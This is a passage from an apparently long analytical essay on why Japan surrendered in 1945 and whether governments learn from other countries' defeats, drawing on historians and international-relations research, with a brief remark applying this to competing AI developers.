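Historians still disagree about whether a better Allied offer would have ended the war sooner. Hasegawa thinks it might have, if Stalin had signed the declaration and if it had promised a constitutional monarchy. Frank replies that Ambassador Sato proposed much the same terms to his own government in July, unconditional surrender with the imperial house preserved, and that Togo rejected them. This does not quite settle the matter, because Sato was making a private suggestion and not relaying an Allied offer. But Togo's rejection shows that a promise about the throne would not have been enough for the government as it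 stood in July. Hasegawa himself concedes that the army would still have demanded more.

### 6 to 8 August: Hiroshima

An American bomber dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima at about 8:15 a.m. on 6 August. It killed at least 70,000 people immediately, and many more died later from radiation and other injuries. In Tokyo, the army learned only the next morning that a single bomb had destroyed the city. Radio monitors had also picked up President Harry Truman's announcement that the bomb was atomic.

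The cabinet met on 7 August. Togo reported the American warnings that more bombs would follow unless Japan made peace. Anami dismissed them as propaganda, and the army insisted on an investigation before anyone admitted that the weapon was atomic. The ministers sent a team to Hiroshima and decided to protest against the bomb through Switzerland and the Red Cross. Afterwards, Togo sent Sato an urgent telegram telling him to get an answer from the Soviets.

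Toyoda accepted that the Americans might have built an atomic bomb, but he argued that they could have only enough material for a few and that world opinion might stop them from using more. Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, doubted that even the Americans could make many. He wrote in his diary on 7 August that the news had seriously disturbed him but that Japan must be tenacious and fight on. After the war, he added that Tokyo had not suffered the attack and that people had grown used to air raids. Army planners also believed that the bomb would be of little use on a battlefield where the two sides were close together.

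These men had some grounds for discounting the bomb, because scientists in Japan's own small atomic programme had learned how slow and expensive it was to produce fissile material. Frank calls their doubts rational for this reason, and adds that a harmless demonstration would hardly have persuaded them that the United States had an arsenal. They were partly right, since the Americans had only two or three bombs ready in August. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had predicted that ending the war would take two bombs, one to prove that the weapon existed and another to suggest that there were many.

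The bomb had a greater effect on the emperor. On 8 August, he met Togo in a new shelter that his staff thought more likely to withstand an atomic attack. By Togo's account, Hirohito said that the new weapon had made it "less and less possible to continue the war". He wanted an early peace, though he still hoped for some bargaining over terms. Togo and Suzuki agreed that the Big Six should meet, but the meeting had to wait until the next morning because some of the military members had other engagements.

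### 9 and 10 August: the Soviet attack, Nagasaki and the deadlock

In Moscow on the evening of 8 August, Sato saw the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. He expected an answer about Konoe's mission, but Molotov handed him a declaration of war. Sato's telegram never reached Tokyo, and the government learned of the invasion of Manchuria from a news agency at about four in the morning on 9 August. Togo repeatedly asked the caller if he was sure.

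Kawabe wrote in his diary that his judgment had been wrong, but concluded that Japan must go on fighting for its honour. He drew up plans to proclaim martial law, dismiss the cabinet and govern through the military, and Anami approved them.

The Big Six met that morning and, for the first time, seriously discussed whether to accept the Potsdam Declaration. While they were talking, they heard that the Americans had dropped a second atomic bomb, this one on Nagasaki. The bomb killed at least 39,000 people immediately. The news weakened Toyoda's argument that the Americans could have only a few bombs and that world opinion might stop them from using more. But according to Hasegawa, it did not change anyone's position.

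Suzuki, Togo and Yonai wanted to accept the declaration on the single condition that the imperial institution survive. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda demanded three more conditions: Japan would disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and avoid foreign occupation. These three had softened their position, since Anami had earlier refused to discuss any terms based on defeat, but the Allies would almost certainly have treated their conditions as a rejection.

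The cabinet could not agree either. That afternoon, Anami told the ministers that the Americans might have a hundred atomic bombs, which was far too high an estimate, and that Tokyo could be next. He still wanted to fight, and Frank remarks that it is hard to see how he expected such a claim to help his case.

The decisive shift took place among the emperor's advisers. Koichi Kido, his closest confidant, at first accepted the four conditions. During the afternoon, Konoe, the emperor's brother Prince Takamatsu and the former foreign minister Mamoru Shigemitsu persuaded him that only the single condition had a chance. The emperor then agreed too. Less senior officials, including Suzuki's cabinet secretary Hisatsune Sakomizu, had prepared for the unusual step of asking the emperor to settle the disagreement.

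The leaders met in the palace shelter around midnight. Umezu told the emperor that the Soviet attack was unfavourable but did not invalidate the plan to defend the home islands. Kiichiro Hiranuma, the president of the Privy Council, warned that hunger and disorder at home might become more dangerous than peace. Suzuki then asked Hirohito to decide, and in the early hours of 10 August Hirohito sided with Togo. The cabinet, including the three opponents, voted to make his decision official.

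At Hiranuma's urging, the message to the Allies said that Japan accepted the declaration on the understanding that it did not prejudice the emperor's prerogatives "as a Sovereign Ruler". Frank reads this as a demand that could have let the emperor veto the occupation's reforms. Meanwhile, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission.

### 11 to 15 August: the second decision and the coup

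The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, replied that the emperor and the government would be subject to the Allied commander and that the Japanese people would choose their form of government. This reopened the dispute in Tokyo. Umezu and Toyoda warned the emperor in a memorandum that accepting these terms would make Japan a "slave nation". The emperor told them they had jumped to conclusions.

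On 13 August, the cabinet split as it had before. Anami said that Japan still had some power to fight. Suzuki refused to delay a decision. He argued that if Japan missed its chance, the Soviet Union would take Manchuria, Korea and Hokkaido, the northernmost of Japan's main islands. "We must end the war when we can deal with the United States," he said.

This time Hirohito summoned the leaders himself. On the morning of 14 August, he told them to accept Byrnes's terms, saying that further war would reduce the nation to ashes. He also agreed to record an announcement for the radio. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda had again argued against acceptance, but they obeyed him as they had before.

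That night, a group of middle-ranking army officers seized the palace and searched unsuccessfully for the recording, hoping to prevent the surrender. They had earlier appealed to Anami, whose support might have brought much of the army over to them, but he refused to betray the emperor and killed himself before the broadcast. The coup failed because the senior officers did not join it, including some who hated the surrender as much as the plotters did. At midday on 15 August, the Japanese public heard Hirohito's voice for the first time, in a broadcast that announced the surrender without using the word.

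### The armies that had not been beaten

Frank divides the surrender into two steps. Someone with the authority had to decide to surrender, and then the armed forces had to obey. American commanders had worried about the second step since the spring, because no Japanese unit had surrendered as a body during the war. After the emperor's first decision, Kawabe also doubted that the commanders overseas would comply.

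Two of the three most important commanders at first refused to surrender. General Yasuji Okamura commanded about a million men in China, and Field Marshal Hisaichi Terauchi commanded the forces in Southeast Asia. Together, they led between a quarter and a third of all Japanese troops. Okamura's army had carried out its largest offensive of the war the year before, and much of it could still fight well. He protested that such an army could not surrender to a Chinese government that he regarded as the beaten side. He did not consider his own army defeated, even though Japan's cities were in ruins and its navy was lost.

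The emperor sent members of the imperial family to give the overseas commanders his orders in person. On 17 August he also issued a separate message to the armed forces, giving a reason for surrender that he had left out of the broadcast. According to the translation at WW2DB, a history website, he said that "now that the Soviet Union has entered the war against us", fighting on would endanger "the very foundation of the Empire's existence". The message did not mention the atomic bomb. By 20 August, Okamura had agreed to send envoys to the Chinese, according to that week's newspaper report *Capitulation in China*, and his army formally surrendered in Nanjing on 9 September.

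Even after the emperor decided to surrender, it was not certain that his forces would obey. When Soviet troops landed in the Kuril Islands north of Japan, the local commanders ignored orders to stop fighting and nearly repelled the landing. Yonai later told interrogators that the days after the decision had been his most anxious.

The overseas armies stopped because the emperor ordered them to, though he probably had not persuaded all their commanders that Japan was beaten. Frank thinks the Soviet attack made it easier for them to comply. Commanders in Asia knew little about atomic weapons or the mood in Japan, but they understood what the Red Army could do to them.

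### What caused the surrender

Historians disagree about which of these events mattered most. Sadao Asada and Frank give most weight to the atomic bomb, Hasegawa to the Soviet attack, and Robert Pape to Japan's hopeless military position. Ward Wilson doubts that the bomb mattered much.

The best evidence that the bomb led Japan to surrender is what the emperor said and wrote. On 8 August, before anyone in Tokyo knew of the Soviet attack, he told Togo that the war had to end soon. In his surrender broadcast he blamed a "new and most cruel bomb" and did not name the Soviet Union. Soon afterwards he wrote in a private letter to his son that Japan had exalted fighting spirit and neglected science. The army had hoped to win better terms by fighting a great battle against an American invasion. Suzuki told American interrogators in December 1945 that the bomb had defeated this strategy, because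 an enemy with such a weapon no longer needed to land. Asada adds that the bomb struck the homeland without warning, whereas the army had half expected the Soviet attack, which fell on distant Manchuria.

Hasegawa answers most of this point by point. He argues that Hirohito's talk of bargaining on 8 August referred to Moscow's mediation, because that was the only bargaining under way. Togo's telegram of 7 August shows that the government was still following its old policy. Suzuki gave his account after both bombs and the Soviet attack, and the Japanese word for "atomic bomb" does not distinguish one bomb from two. The army was not really prepared for a Soviet attack either. In July the General Staff had judged an attack that year unlikely, and it overruled the officers who warned that one might come as early as August.

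His positive evidence is what the leaders did. The Big Six did not meet in the three days after Hiroshima, but they met within hours of learning that the Soviets had attacked in Manchuria. The attack ended their hope of Soviet mediation and forced the government to decide whether to accept the Potsdam terms. Toyoda later testified that it had done more than the atomic bombs to hasten the surrender. Suzuki's fear of losing Hokkaido to the Soviets suggests that leaders who wanted to save the throne had another motive to surrender, since they expected better treatment from the Americans than from the communists.

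Frank distrusts testimony given years later and prefers what people wrote at the time. From those records, he points out that Kawabe responded to the Soviet attack with a plan for military rule, and that Umezu told the emperor that the defence of the home islands could go ahead. The first reports from Manchuria also badly understated the invasion, mentioning three Soviet infantry divisions when there were fifteen. Hasegawa replies that the undercount hardly matters, because Togo did not need to know the number of divisions to see that Moscow would not mediate.

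The rule about late testimony weakens the evidence on both sides. The emperor's words to Togo on 8 August come from Togo's memoirs, which appeared in 1952. There is even weaker support for the claim that Togo proposed accepting the Potsdam terms at the cabinet meeting of 7 August. Burr, summarising a Foreign Ministry compilation, accepts it, but Hasegawa traces it to Sakomizu's postwar testimony alone, and Togo later described something closer to a report of what the Americans were broadcasting. Officials also burned many documents at the end of the war, and several survivors wanted to protect the emperor's reputation.

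Pape's *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993) emphasises the military balance rather than the shock of any one event. He argued that the naval blockade had already crippled Japan's ability to equip its forces, and that the Soviet attack then convinced the army that it could not hold the home islands. In his view, killing civilians did little to end the war, whether with atomic or conventional bombs. The Tokyo raid supports his argument, but Umezu's statement to the emperor that the defence could still succeed counts against it. Kawabe's diary partly supports it, since he admitted that he could not have promised the emperor victory either, and that he had resisted surrender out of sentiment.

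Ward Wilson argues in *The Winning Weapon?* (2007) that Japan's leaders had two plans for avoiding unconditional surrender, either getting the Soviets to mediate or inflicting heavy casualties on the Americans in a last battle. In his view, both plans could still have worked after Hiroshima, but the Soviet attack made them impossible. He also compares Hiroshima with the dozens of cities that conventional bombing had already burned without making the leaders surrender.

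Wilson's argument about the two plans is convincing on mediation, which the Japanese still hoped for after Hiroshima but gave up on 9 August. His claim about the last battle is more doubtful. The Soviets had few ships to carry an army to Japan, and the defence of Kyushu did not depend directly on Manchuria. Hasegawa counters that the Soviets could have landed on weakly defended Hokkaido, and quotes an earlier book in which Frank himself thought such a landing had a good chance of success. The bomb threatened the plan for a last battle in a different way, by giving the Americans a reason not to land. But American planners never dropped the invasion in favour of atomic bombing alone, so the Japanese army officers who still expected a landing were not being unreasonable.

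The bomb may also have mattered as an excuse. Sakomizu said it let the armed forces believe that science had beaten them, not a braver enemy. Yonai told an aide on 12 August that the bombs and the Soviet attack were "gifts from the gods", because leaders could now end the war without admitting that they feared conditions at home. An excuse still counts as a cause if it helps people accept something they would otherwise resist.

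Yonai's remark also points to the situation at home, a cause that tends to be overlooked in the argument over the bomb and the Soviets. The average diet had fallen from about 2,000 calories a day in 1941 to 1,640 in 1945, and the leaders feared that hungry people would turn against the throne. Konoe, Kido, Togo, Anami, Umezu and Kawabe all raised the danger of unrest at some point that year. The emperor cited the situation at home when he explained his decision on 10 August. Frank therefore treats the fear of unrest as a cause in its own right, along with the bombing and the emperor's loss of faith in the last battle. However, American bombing and the blockade had done most to produce that fear.

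The evidence suggests that Hiroshima made the emperor and the moderates more anxious to end the war, and that the Soviet attack then removed the alternative that had let them put off accepting the Allied terms. Hasegawa therefore has the stronger argument about why the policy changed on 9 August. But the bomb may still have been necessary, because the men who acted that day had known about Hiroshima for two days.

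### What one shock did

For just under three days, Hiroshima was the only new shock. The government did not change its policy in that time, which is the strongest reason to doubt that one bomb would have brought surrender. But the army's investigators had barely had time to report. Before he knew of the Soviet attack, Suzuki had also ordered a meeting to discuss ending the war, according to the memoirs Sakomizu published in 1964. Nobody can know what that meeting would have decided without the attack.

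Historians disagree widely about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack alone would have ended the war. Hasegawa thinks that the Soviet attack alone would almost certainly have ended it before the planned invasion on 1 November, and that the two bombs alone probably would not have. Barton Bernstein also thought that Soviet entry without the bomb, combined with the blockade and ordinary bombing, would far more likely than not have led to surrender by November. Asada thought that Japan might have fought on. Removing one shock would have prolonged the war if Japan needed both to surrender, but would have changed little if either was enough. The events of August 1945 are consistent with both possibilities, because the shocks came within days of each other.

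Earlier disasters had more time to bring about a surrender on their own. The loss of Saipan brought down a prime minister but left the army's veto in place. The Tokyo raid killed more people in one night than the Hiroshima bomb killed immediately, yet Japan did not surrender in the nearly five months between them. Neither Saipan nor the raid ruled out a costly last battle or a deal through Moscow. The size of a disaster seems to have mattered less than whether it destroyed the plan Japan's leaders were relying on. The comparison is imperfect because hunger and losses had weakened the country further by August, when the same raid might have had more effect.

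The shocks did not persuade Anami, Umezu and Toyoda, who argued against the Allied terms on 9 August and again on 14 August. The war ended because the emperor overruled them and they obeyed. Without someone they would obey, the council might have stayed deadlocked after the same disasters, or the officers who wanted to fight on might have taken power. Kawabe had proposed military rule within hours of the Soviet attack, and Anami, the army minister, had agreed to it.

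## Whether countries learn from defeats suffered by others

Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, three months before Japan did. The next day, Suzuki's cabinet announced that Japan's war aims had not changed. Togo complained that Germany had broken its promise not to make a separate peace, and later that month Japan cancelled its treaties with Germany. In mid-May, the Big Six met without their staffs and agreed to approach Moscow, because Germany's surrender had freed the Soviet army to move east, but they kept their plan for a last battle.

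Germany's defeat in 1945 gave Japan's leaders about as clear a warning as they could have had. Germany had fought some of the same enemies to the end, and had finished with its cities in ruins and foreign troops in its capital. Japan kept fighting after Germany surrendered, which gives some reason to doubt that countries learn from the defeats of others, but it is only one case. In both world wars, other countries stopped fighting soon after their allies collapsed, and armies have often studied foreign wars closely and changed as a result.

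### Two lessons an onlooker can draw

A government that watches another lose a war can learn to fight better, keeping its aims but changing its weapons, tactics or alliances. It can instead learn not to fight, and give up the war or the aim behind it.

Jack Levy (1994) drew a similar distinction in *Learning and foreign policy*, a review of research on how governments use past experience. In simple learning, a government finds better means to the same ends, while in complex learning it reconsiders the ends. Organisation theorists call these single-loop and double-loop learning. A thermostat that switches on the heating whenever a room falls below 20 degrees is an example of the single loop, and someone asking whether 20 degrees is the right temperature adds the second loop.

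Even a country that is itself defeated may learn mainly how to fight. Levy thinks Americans probably learned more from the Vietnam War about how to conduct a war, and about the need for support at home, than about when to intervene.

He also separates learning from what he calls structural adjustment, in which a government changes its policy because its circumstances have changed. Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 5. With a strong ally, a government has a 50 percent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 45 to it. If the ally collapses and the chance drops to 20 percent, fighting is worth only 15. The government will now accept a settlement worth 25, which it would have refused before, without necessarily having learned anything about war.

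The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a government that lowers its estimate of its chances has changed a belief. But it suggests that the most informative countries to study are those that resembled the loser without depending on it. If they stop fighting too, they have probably learned something from the defeat. Japan in May 1945 nearly fits this description. Germany was fighting on the other side of the world and had never done much to defend Japan, although its surrender did free Allied forces for the Pacific.

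### European armies and the Russo-Japanese War

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 is the usual example of a failure to learn from a foreign war. European and American armies sent officers to watch it, and they saw what trenches, barbed wire, machine guns and modern artillery did to attacking infantry. Japan lost nearly 60,000 men killed or wounded in the siege of Port Arthur alone. Nine years later, France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary all opened the First World War with offensives, and their armies suffered enormous losses within weeks.

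The observers of the Russo-Japanese War had some reason to favour the attack, however, because the Japanese had attacked and won. An officer who watched them take Port Arthur could reasonably conclude that determined infantry would get through modern defences if their commander accepted heavy casualties. Armies also changed some of their methods after the war. The German army, for instance, acquired more machine guns and heavy howitzers, and its plan to march through Belgium was partly meant to avoid the French fortresses.

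The observers' conclusions fitted what their armies already believed about morale and the attack. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* argues more generally that once a lesson becomes part of a political culture, it makes policymakers more receptive to some later lessons and less receptive to others.

The case is weaker evidence for the claim than it first appears, because Russia, which had suffered the defeat itself, also attacked in 1914, less than ten years later. Its war plan of 1910 was cautious, but within two years its generals, under pressure from their French allies, had revised the plan to include an early invasion of East Prussia.

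### The armistices of autumn 1918

In the best-known chain of surrenders, Bulgaria signed an armistice on 29 September 1918, the Ottoman Empire on 30 October, Austria-Hungary on 3 November and Germany on 11 November. The dates alone suggest that each government learned from the one before.

All four were losing on their own fronts, which suggests otherwise. Allied troops had broken through the Bulgarian lines in Macedonia in mid-September, and some of the retreating soldiers mutinied and marched on Sofia. The British had destroyed most of the Ottoman forces in Palestine before Bulgaria signed. Austria-Hungary had publicly proposed peace talks two weeks before Bulgaria's armistice. By the time it signed its own armistice, its army in Italy was disintegrating and several of its peoples had declared independence.

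Bulgaria's departure made things worse for the other Central Powers. The railway that carried German supplies to Constantinople ran through Bulgaria, and the Allies could now approach the city from the west. Austria-Hungary had to find troops for a southern frontier that the Bulgarians had been covering.

Germany is the best case for learning. On 29 September, the day Bulgaria signed, General Erich Ludendorff told his government that it needed an armistice at once. A few days later his superior, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, explained why in a letter to the new chancellor, beginning with the collapse of the Macedonian front and the resulting drain on German reserves in the west. He was complaining about missing troops and did not discuss whether Germany had been wrong to fight. The generals also had to consider the western front, where the Allies had begun a series of offensives on 26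 September and British troops broke through the main Hindenburg Line on the 29th. Both men had an obvious interest in blaming an ally for their own army's troubles.

Germany signed its armistice after the Ottomans and the Austrians, but it cannot have been copying them. It had asked President Wilson for an armistice in early October 1918, weeks before either of them signed.

*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* gives a more general reason to doubt that such sequences show countries learning from one another. It shows that policies can spread in much the same pattern whether governments watch one another or learn only from their own experience. The model concerns ordinary public policy, but the same problem arises in wartime. Four exhausted states under attack from one coalition might well have stopped fighting within weeks of each other even if none had known what the others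 were doing.

Russia's collapse a year earlier makes it easier to tell whether countries stopped fighting because they had learned from an ally's defeat or because they had lost its protection. In December 1917, the new Bolshevik government stopped fighting. Russia's allies could all see that the war had destroyed a great power, but France, Britain and Italy fought on. Romania signed an armistice the same month, because Russian troops had held much of its front and it could not keep fighting without them. Romania re-entered the war on 10 November 1918, when Germany was beaten and the war was one day from ending, so it had evidently not come to regard fighting Germany as a mistake.

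The comparison is imperfect because France, Britain and Italy expected large American reinforcements, while Romania had no comparable help. But this is also a difference in protection, so it supports the same explanation. Britain's decision to fight on in 1940 supports it too, because Britain had lost its main ally but still had the sea between itself and the German army.

### How Germany's allies left the Second World War

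Between September 1943 and September 1944, Italy, Romania, Bulgaria and Finland all abandoned Germany. In most of these cases, the enemy had already arrived. The Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July 1943, the king dismissed Mussolini two weeks later, and Italy signed an armistice on 3 September. In Romania, King Michael had the dictator Ion Antonescu arrested on 23 August 1944, three days after a Soviet offensive broke through the front. Bulgaria had never declared war on the Soviet Union, and it left the alliance only as the Soviet army reached its border.

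Finland shows that a government can learn from a partner's defeat long before it acts on the lesson. The last German troops at Stalingrad surrendered on 2 February 1943. Although no Finnish troops had fought there, Finnish leaders met at Marshal Mannerheim's headquarters the next day and concluded that Germany would probably lose and that Finland should look for a way out of the war. But the country depended on German grain and weapons, and in the spring of 1944 its parliament rejected the Soviet terms. Finland stopped fighting in September 1944, nineteen months after the meeting, when a Soviet summer offensive had already taken its second city, Vyborg.

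Hungary learned something similar, partly from its own losses on the Don in January 1943, but never managed to act on it. A country that wants to leave a losing coalition may be stopped by its own ally, as Hungary was by Germany. In September 1943 the Hungarian government secretly agreed to surrender to the British once Allied troops reached its frontier. Germany occupied the country the following March. When the regent, Miklós Horthy, announced an armistice in October 1944, the Germans kidnapped his son and installed a fascist government, which kept Hungary in the war.

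The lesson these governments learned was also fairly narrow. Finland's leaders concluded that Germany would lose this war, a judgment about the odds that a government can make without changing its view of war or of its own aims. After leaving the losing side, Italy, Romania, Bulgaria and Finland all went on to fight German troops, which the Soviet Union had demanded of the last three.

### How armies learn from other people's wars

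Countries learn a great deal about how to fight from watching other countries' wars. In *Other People's Wars*, Sterling (2021) examined how well the American armed forces had learned from four foreign wars that the United States had studied at important moments: the Crimean War of the 1850s, the Russo-Japanese War, the Spanish Civil War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. For each war, he traced what the observers reported and what the army, navy or air force then did about it.

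According to CIMSEC's review of *Other People's Wars*, Sterling distinguishes drawing a lesson, which means reaching a valid conclusion about a foreign conflict, from learning it, which requires the organisation to change what it does. He calls the American effort to learn from the Crimean War partial but precedent-setting. The three American officers who travelled to Europe in 1855 reached Sevastopol only after the city had fallen. One of them, George McClellan, came home with ideas for a new cavalry saddle, which the army adopted and kept for decades.

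Studying the 1973 war led to much larger changes. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October with modern Soviet weapons. Egyptian infantry destroyed many Israeli tanks with guided missiles, and anti-aircraft missiles kept much of the Israeli air force away from the battlefield. Israel recovered and surrounded an Egyptian army before the fighting ended in late October. In under three weeks, the two sides together lost more tanks than the US Army had in Europe.

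The US Army had just come out of Vietnam and expected any large war to be against the Soviet Union in West Germany, where it would face the weapons used against Israel in 1973, but in greater numbers. In early 1974 it sent a team to Israel that included Donn Starry, the general in charge of its armour school. The team walked the battlefields and questioned Israeli commanders. It concluded that modern weapons had made the first battle of a war far more destructive, that tanks needed infantry and artillery close by, and that well-trained crews could beat a much larger force.

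General William DePuy, who ran the army's new training command, built these conclusions into the 1976 field manual. It told American soldiers that they should expect to fight outnumbered and that they had to win the first battle. The army also made its exercises more realistic, and in the early 1980s it opened a desert training centre where units fought a mock Soviet regiment. Many officers thought the manual too defensive, and the army replaced it in 1982, but the changes in training lasted.

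The war's influence is easy to overstate. DePuy already wanted to turn the army's attention back to Europe before the war began, and the Israeli experience gave him evidence for doing so. Levy warns that leaders sometimes cite the past to support decisions they have already made. Still, many details of the new doctrine, such as how to suppress anti-tank missiles, came from studying the battles.

The 1973 Arab-Israeli war helped bring about China's military strategy of 1980, though China was allied with neither side. In *Active Defense* (2019), the MIT political scientist M. Taylor Fravel studied Chinese military strategy since 1949 using party documents, official chronologies and memoirs. He counts nine national strategies and considers three of them, those of 1956, 1980 and 1993, major changes. He argues that China makes a major change when the way other countries fight wars has shifted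 significantly and the Communist Party's leaders are united enough to let senior officers respond.

In January 1993, nearly two years after the Gulf War, China's leaders adopted a strategy for winning local wars under "high-technology conditions". In early 1991, an American-led coalition had bombed Iraq for more than five weeks and then driven its army out of Kuwait in a hundred hours of ground fighting. Iraq had a large army with many Soviet and Chinese tanks, so Chinese officers could see what might happen to their own army. Fravel attributes the delay in changing strategy to the split in the party after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, which its leaders had largely overcome by late 1992.

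Other events might also explain the change, especially the collapse of the Soviet Union, which removed the enemy China had been preparing to fight. Fravel replies that China faced no pressing threat at the time, so a foreign war that had changed the standard of modern combat better explains such an ambitious reform.

These cases refute the broad claim. China learned from a defeat it had no part in, and spent decades rebuilding its forces as a result. But neither the American officers nor the Chinese concluded that they should give up the contest they were preparing for. This is partly because armies do the studying, and their schools, staffs and journals exist to work out how to fight. Political leaders decide whether to fight, and they seldom keep a staff to question that decision.

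### The weight of first-hand experience

Foreign policy researchers have mostly found that leaders learn from what happened to them. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis drew on psychological experiments and a wide range of diplomatic history to argue that an event shapes a leader's later judgments most when the leader lived through it, when it came early in adult life or a career, and when it had large consequences for the leader or the country. It matters less to someone who knows many other events to compare it with. Jervis also thought that people pay more attention to what happened than to why, so they may draw the wrong lesson even from a vivid experience. His evidence was a collection of examples and did not measure how much first-hand experience counts.

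In *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, Dan Reiter (1994) tried to measure whether countries learn from defeats suffered by others. He looked at whether small countries allied themselves with a great power or stayed neutral in peacetime after each world war. He expected governments to draw simple lessons from enormous events, repeating what had worked and avoiding what had failed. He counted neutrality as a failure if another country invaded, and judged alliances by comparing a country's wartime losses with its gains in the peace settlement, a measure he admits is crude.

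A country that learned efficiently would look beyond its own history. Suppose neutrality keeps a small country out of a world war six times in ten. A government that studied every neutral country would arrive at roughly that figure, but one that considers only its own record sees a single success or failure. Six in ten such governments will decide that neutrality works and four in ten that it doesn't, although all of them tried the same policy. Reiter himself says that if a country's experience is not peculiar to it, the experience of all small powers is a less biased guide than its own.

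His results suggest that governments mostly ignored that guide. A small country's own experience in the last world war very strongly predicted whether it sought an alliance, while the level of international threat had only marginal effects. Those effects may even have run opposite to the rival theory, which predicts that countries seek allies because they feel threatened. Threat still had some relevance, since adding the remaining variables, including the measures of threat, to the two learning variables improved the statistical fit just enough to pass the usual test of significance.

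Reiter (1996), in *Crucible of Beliefs*, added case studies to the statistics. Among other things, he set out to explain why Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway joined NATO, the Western alliance formed in 1949, while Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland did not. All six had tried to stay neutral in the Second World War, but Germany invaded only the three that later joined.

The Netherlands is the most telling case. In 1914 Germany invaded neutral Belgium but not the Netherlands, which was also neutral. Belgium signed a military accord with France in 1920. The Dutch had watched the invasion from across the border and taken in hundreds of thousands of Belgian refugees, but they gave up neutrality only after Germany invaded and defeated them in May 1940. The theory also has failures, and Reiter notes that Belgium returned to neutrality in 1936, mainly because of its domestic politics.

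Some evidence points the other way. In his notes, Reiter cites a 1978 psychological experiment by Sanford Braver and Van Rohrer, whose title describes the "superiority of vicarious over direct experience" in resolving conflicts between individuals. Finland and Sweden are a recent case among states. They applied to join NATO in May 2022, less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia had not attacked either of them, but they had seen it attack a country without powerful allies, and they gave up their long-standing policies of staying out of alliances. The theory that countries respond to threats explains this better than Reiter's does, at least for Finland, which has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia. Ireland and Switzerland, which are much further away, stayed out of NATO.

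Benjamin Goldsmith, in *Imitation in International Relations* (2003), agrees that earlier studies had found foreign policy learning to rest overwhelmingly on direct experience. But he suspected that researchers had found little learning from other countries' experience because they lacked a theory of where to look for it. He examined the foreign policy beliefs of Russian and Ukrainian elites, and the historical analogies they used. Other countries' successes strongly affected these elites' beliefs after a major failure of their own. If this holds more widely, a country that has failed looks for others' successes to learn from, while another country's failure is a much weaker prompt to a country that hasn't failed itself. The US Army's interest in Israel just after Vietnam fits the pattern of looking to others' successes after a failure.

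Even when individuals learn from a defeat, policy may not change. Levy cites research arguing that Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader from 1982 to 1984, had concluded that the army must withdraw from Afghanistan but that this was politically impossible. He also cites a study of the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961, which found that the US government learned little, partly because subordinates who told the truth put themselves at risk. In both cases the failure was the country's own, and an official who wants to change course because of another country's failure has a harder case to make.

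### When onlookers ask whether to fight

Governments do sometimes use other countries' disasters to decide whether to fight, but they often conclude that they should fight sooner or arm faster. American presidents from Harry Truman to George H. W. Bush argued against backing down by invoking the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. The United States had not been a party to it. Levy lists its use in the debates over Korea, Cuba, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf, and he thinks that Truman, at least, sincerely believed the lesson.

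Levy also mentions a much older example, the British attack on Copenhagen in 1807, in which Britain captured the fleet of neutral Denmark. The memory of this influenced German decisions for a century. When Germany began to build a large navy in the 1890s, its leaders feared that Britain would destroy the ships in harbour before there were enough to defend themselves. They had learned from Denmark's disaster, and they built faster to shorten this dangerous period. The Soviet Union responded similarly to Hiroshima.

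A country can also see another's defeat as an opportunity. Mussolini kept Italy out of the Second World War for its first nine months. On 10 June 1940, when Germany had almost defeated France, he declared war on France and Britain, expecting a quick victory and a share of the gains.

Muammar Gaddafi may have learned restraint from Iraq's defeat. In December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq and less than a week after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein, he announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Fear of sharing Saddam's fate may have influenced him, but he had also been negotiating with Britain and the United States for months and badly wanted an end to sanctions. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow him. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a way of preparing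 Libya for attack. North Korea kept its own nuclear weapons and cited Libya as a reason for doing so.

The historical record underrepresents restraint. When a government decides against a war because it saw another country lose one, historians have no war to study. There may be many such decisions, especially by countries that had not yet committed to fighting. This bias matters less for governments already at war, because historians can see whether they stopped fighting.

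### A narrower claim

A participant in a contest seldom gives up its aim because another party was defeated, if it can still fight and did not depend on that party. The evidence supports this better than the claim that participants do not learn from others' defeats, which is too broad. Japan in May 1945 fits the narrower claim, as do Russia's stronger allies after December 1917. Romania in 1917 and most of the states that changed sides in 1943 and 1944 did give up their aims, but they had lost the forces that protected them or had the enemy at their borders.

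Finland is the hardest case for the narrower claim, because its leaders decided to leave the war when their own front was quiet. It would be a counterexample if they had not depended on Germany and had acted sooner. The evidence also comes mostly from two world wars, in which governments had already lost a great deal and feared what a victorious enemy would do to them. The claim is less certain for a contest in which the participants have lost little, or could stop without putting themselves at a rival's mercy.

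If competitors in AI behave like these governments, they will probably study another developer's disaster closely and correct whatever fault they think caused it, and they may become better at avoiding accidents. But the third premise requires them to conclude that the project itself is too dangerous to continue, and governments at war have usually concluded this only when they were losing too.

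## When defeat changes a country's later conduct

Germany lost the First World War in 1918, after about two million of its soldiers had died, and was at war again by 1939. Since it lost the Second World War in 1945, it has not attacked a neighbour. This difference suggests that losing a war does not by itself make a country restrained. The fourth premise of the AI argument is that a disaster leads governments to hold back. Even the government that suffered the disaster, which may seem the most likely to hold back, might blame something other than its own policy and carry on.

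### The stab-in-the-back myth

When Germany signed the armistice in November 1918, its armies were still in Belgium and northern France, and the Allies had captured almost no German territory. In the east, Germany had defeated Russia and imposed a harsh peace on it eight months earlier. German civilians watched their soldiers march home in good order. In December Friedrich Ebert, the socialist who led the new government, told troops returning to Berlin that "no enemy has vanquished you".

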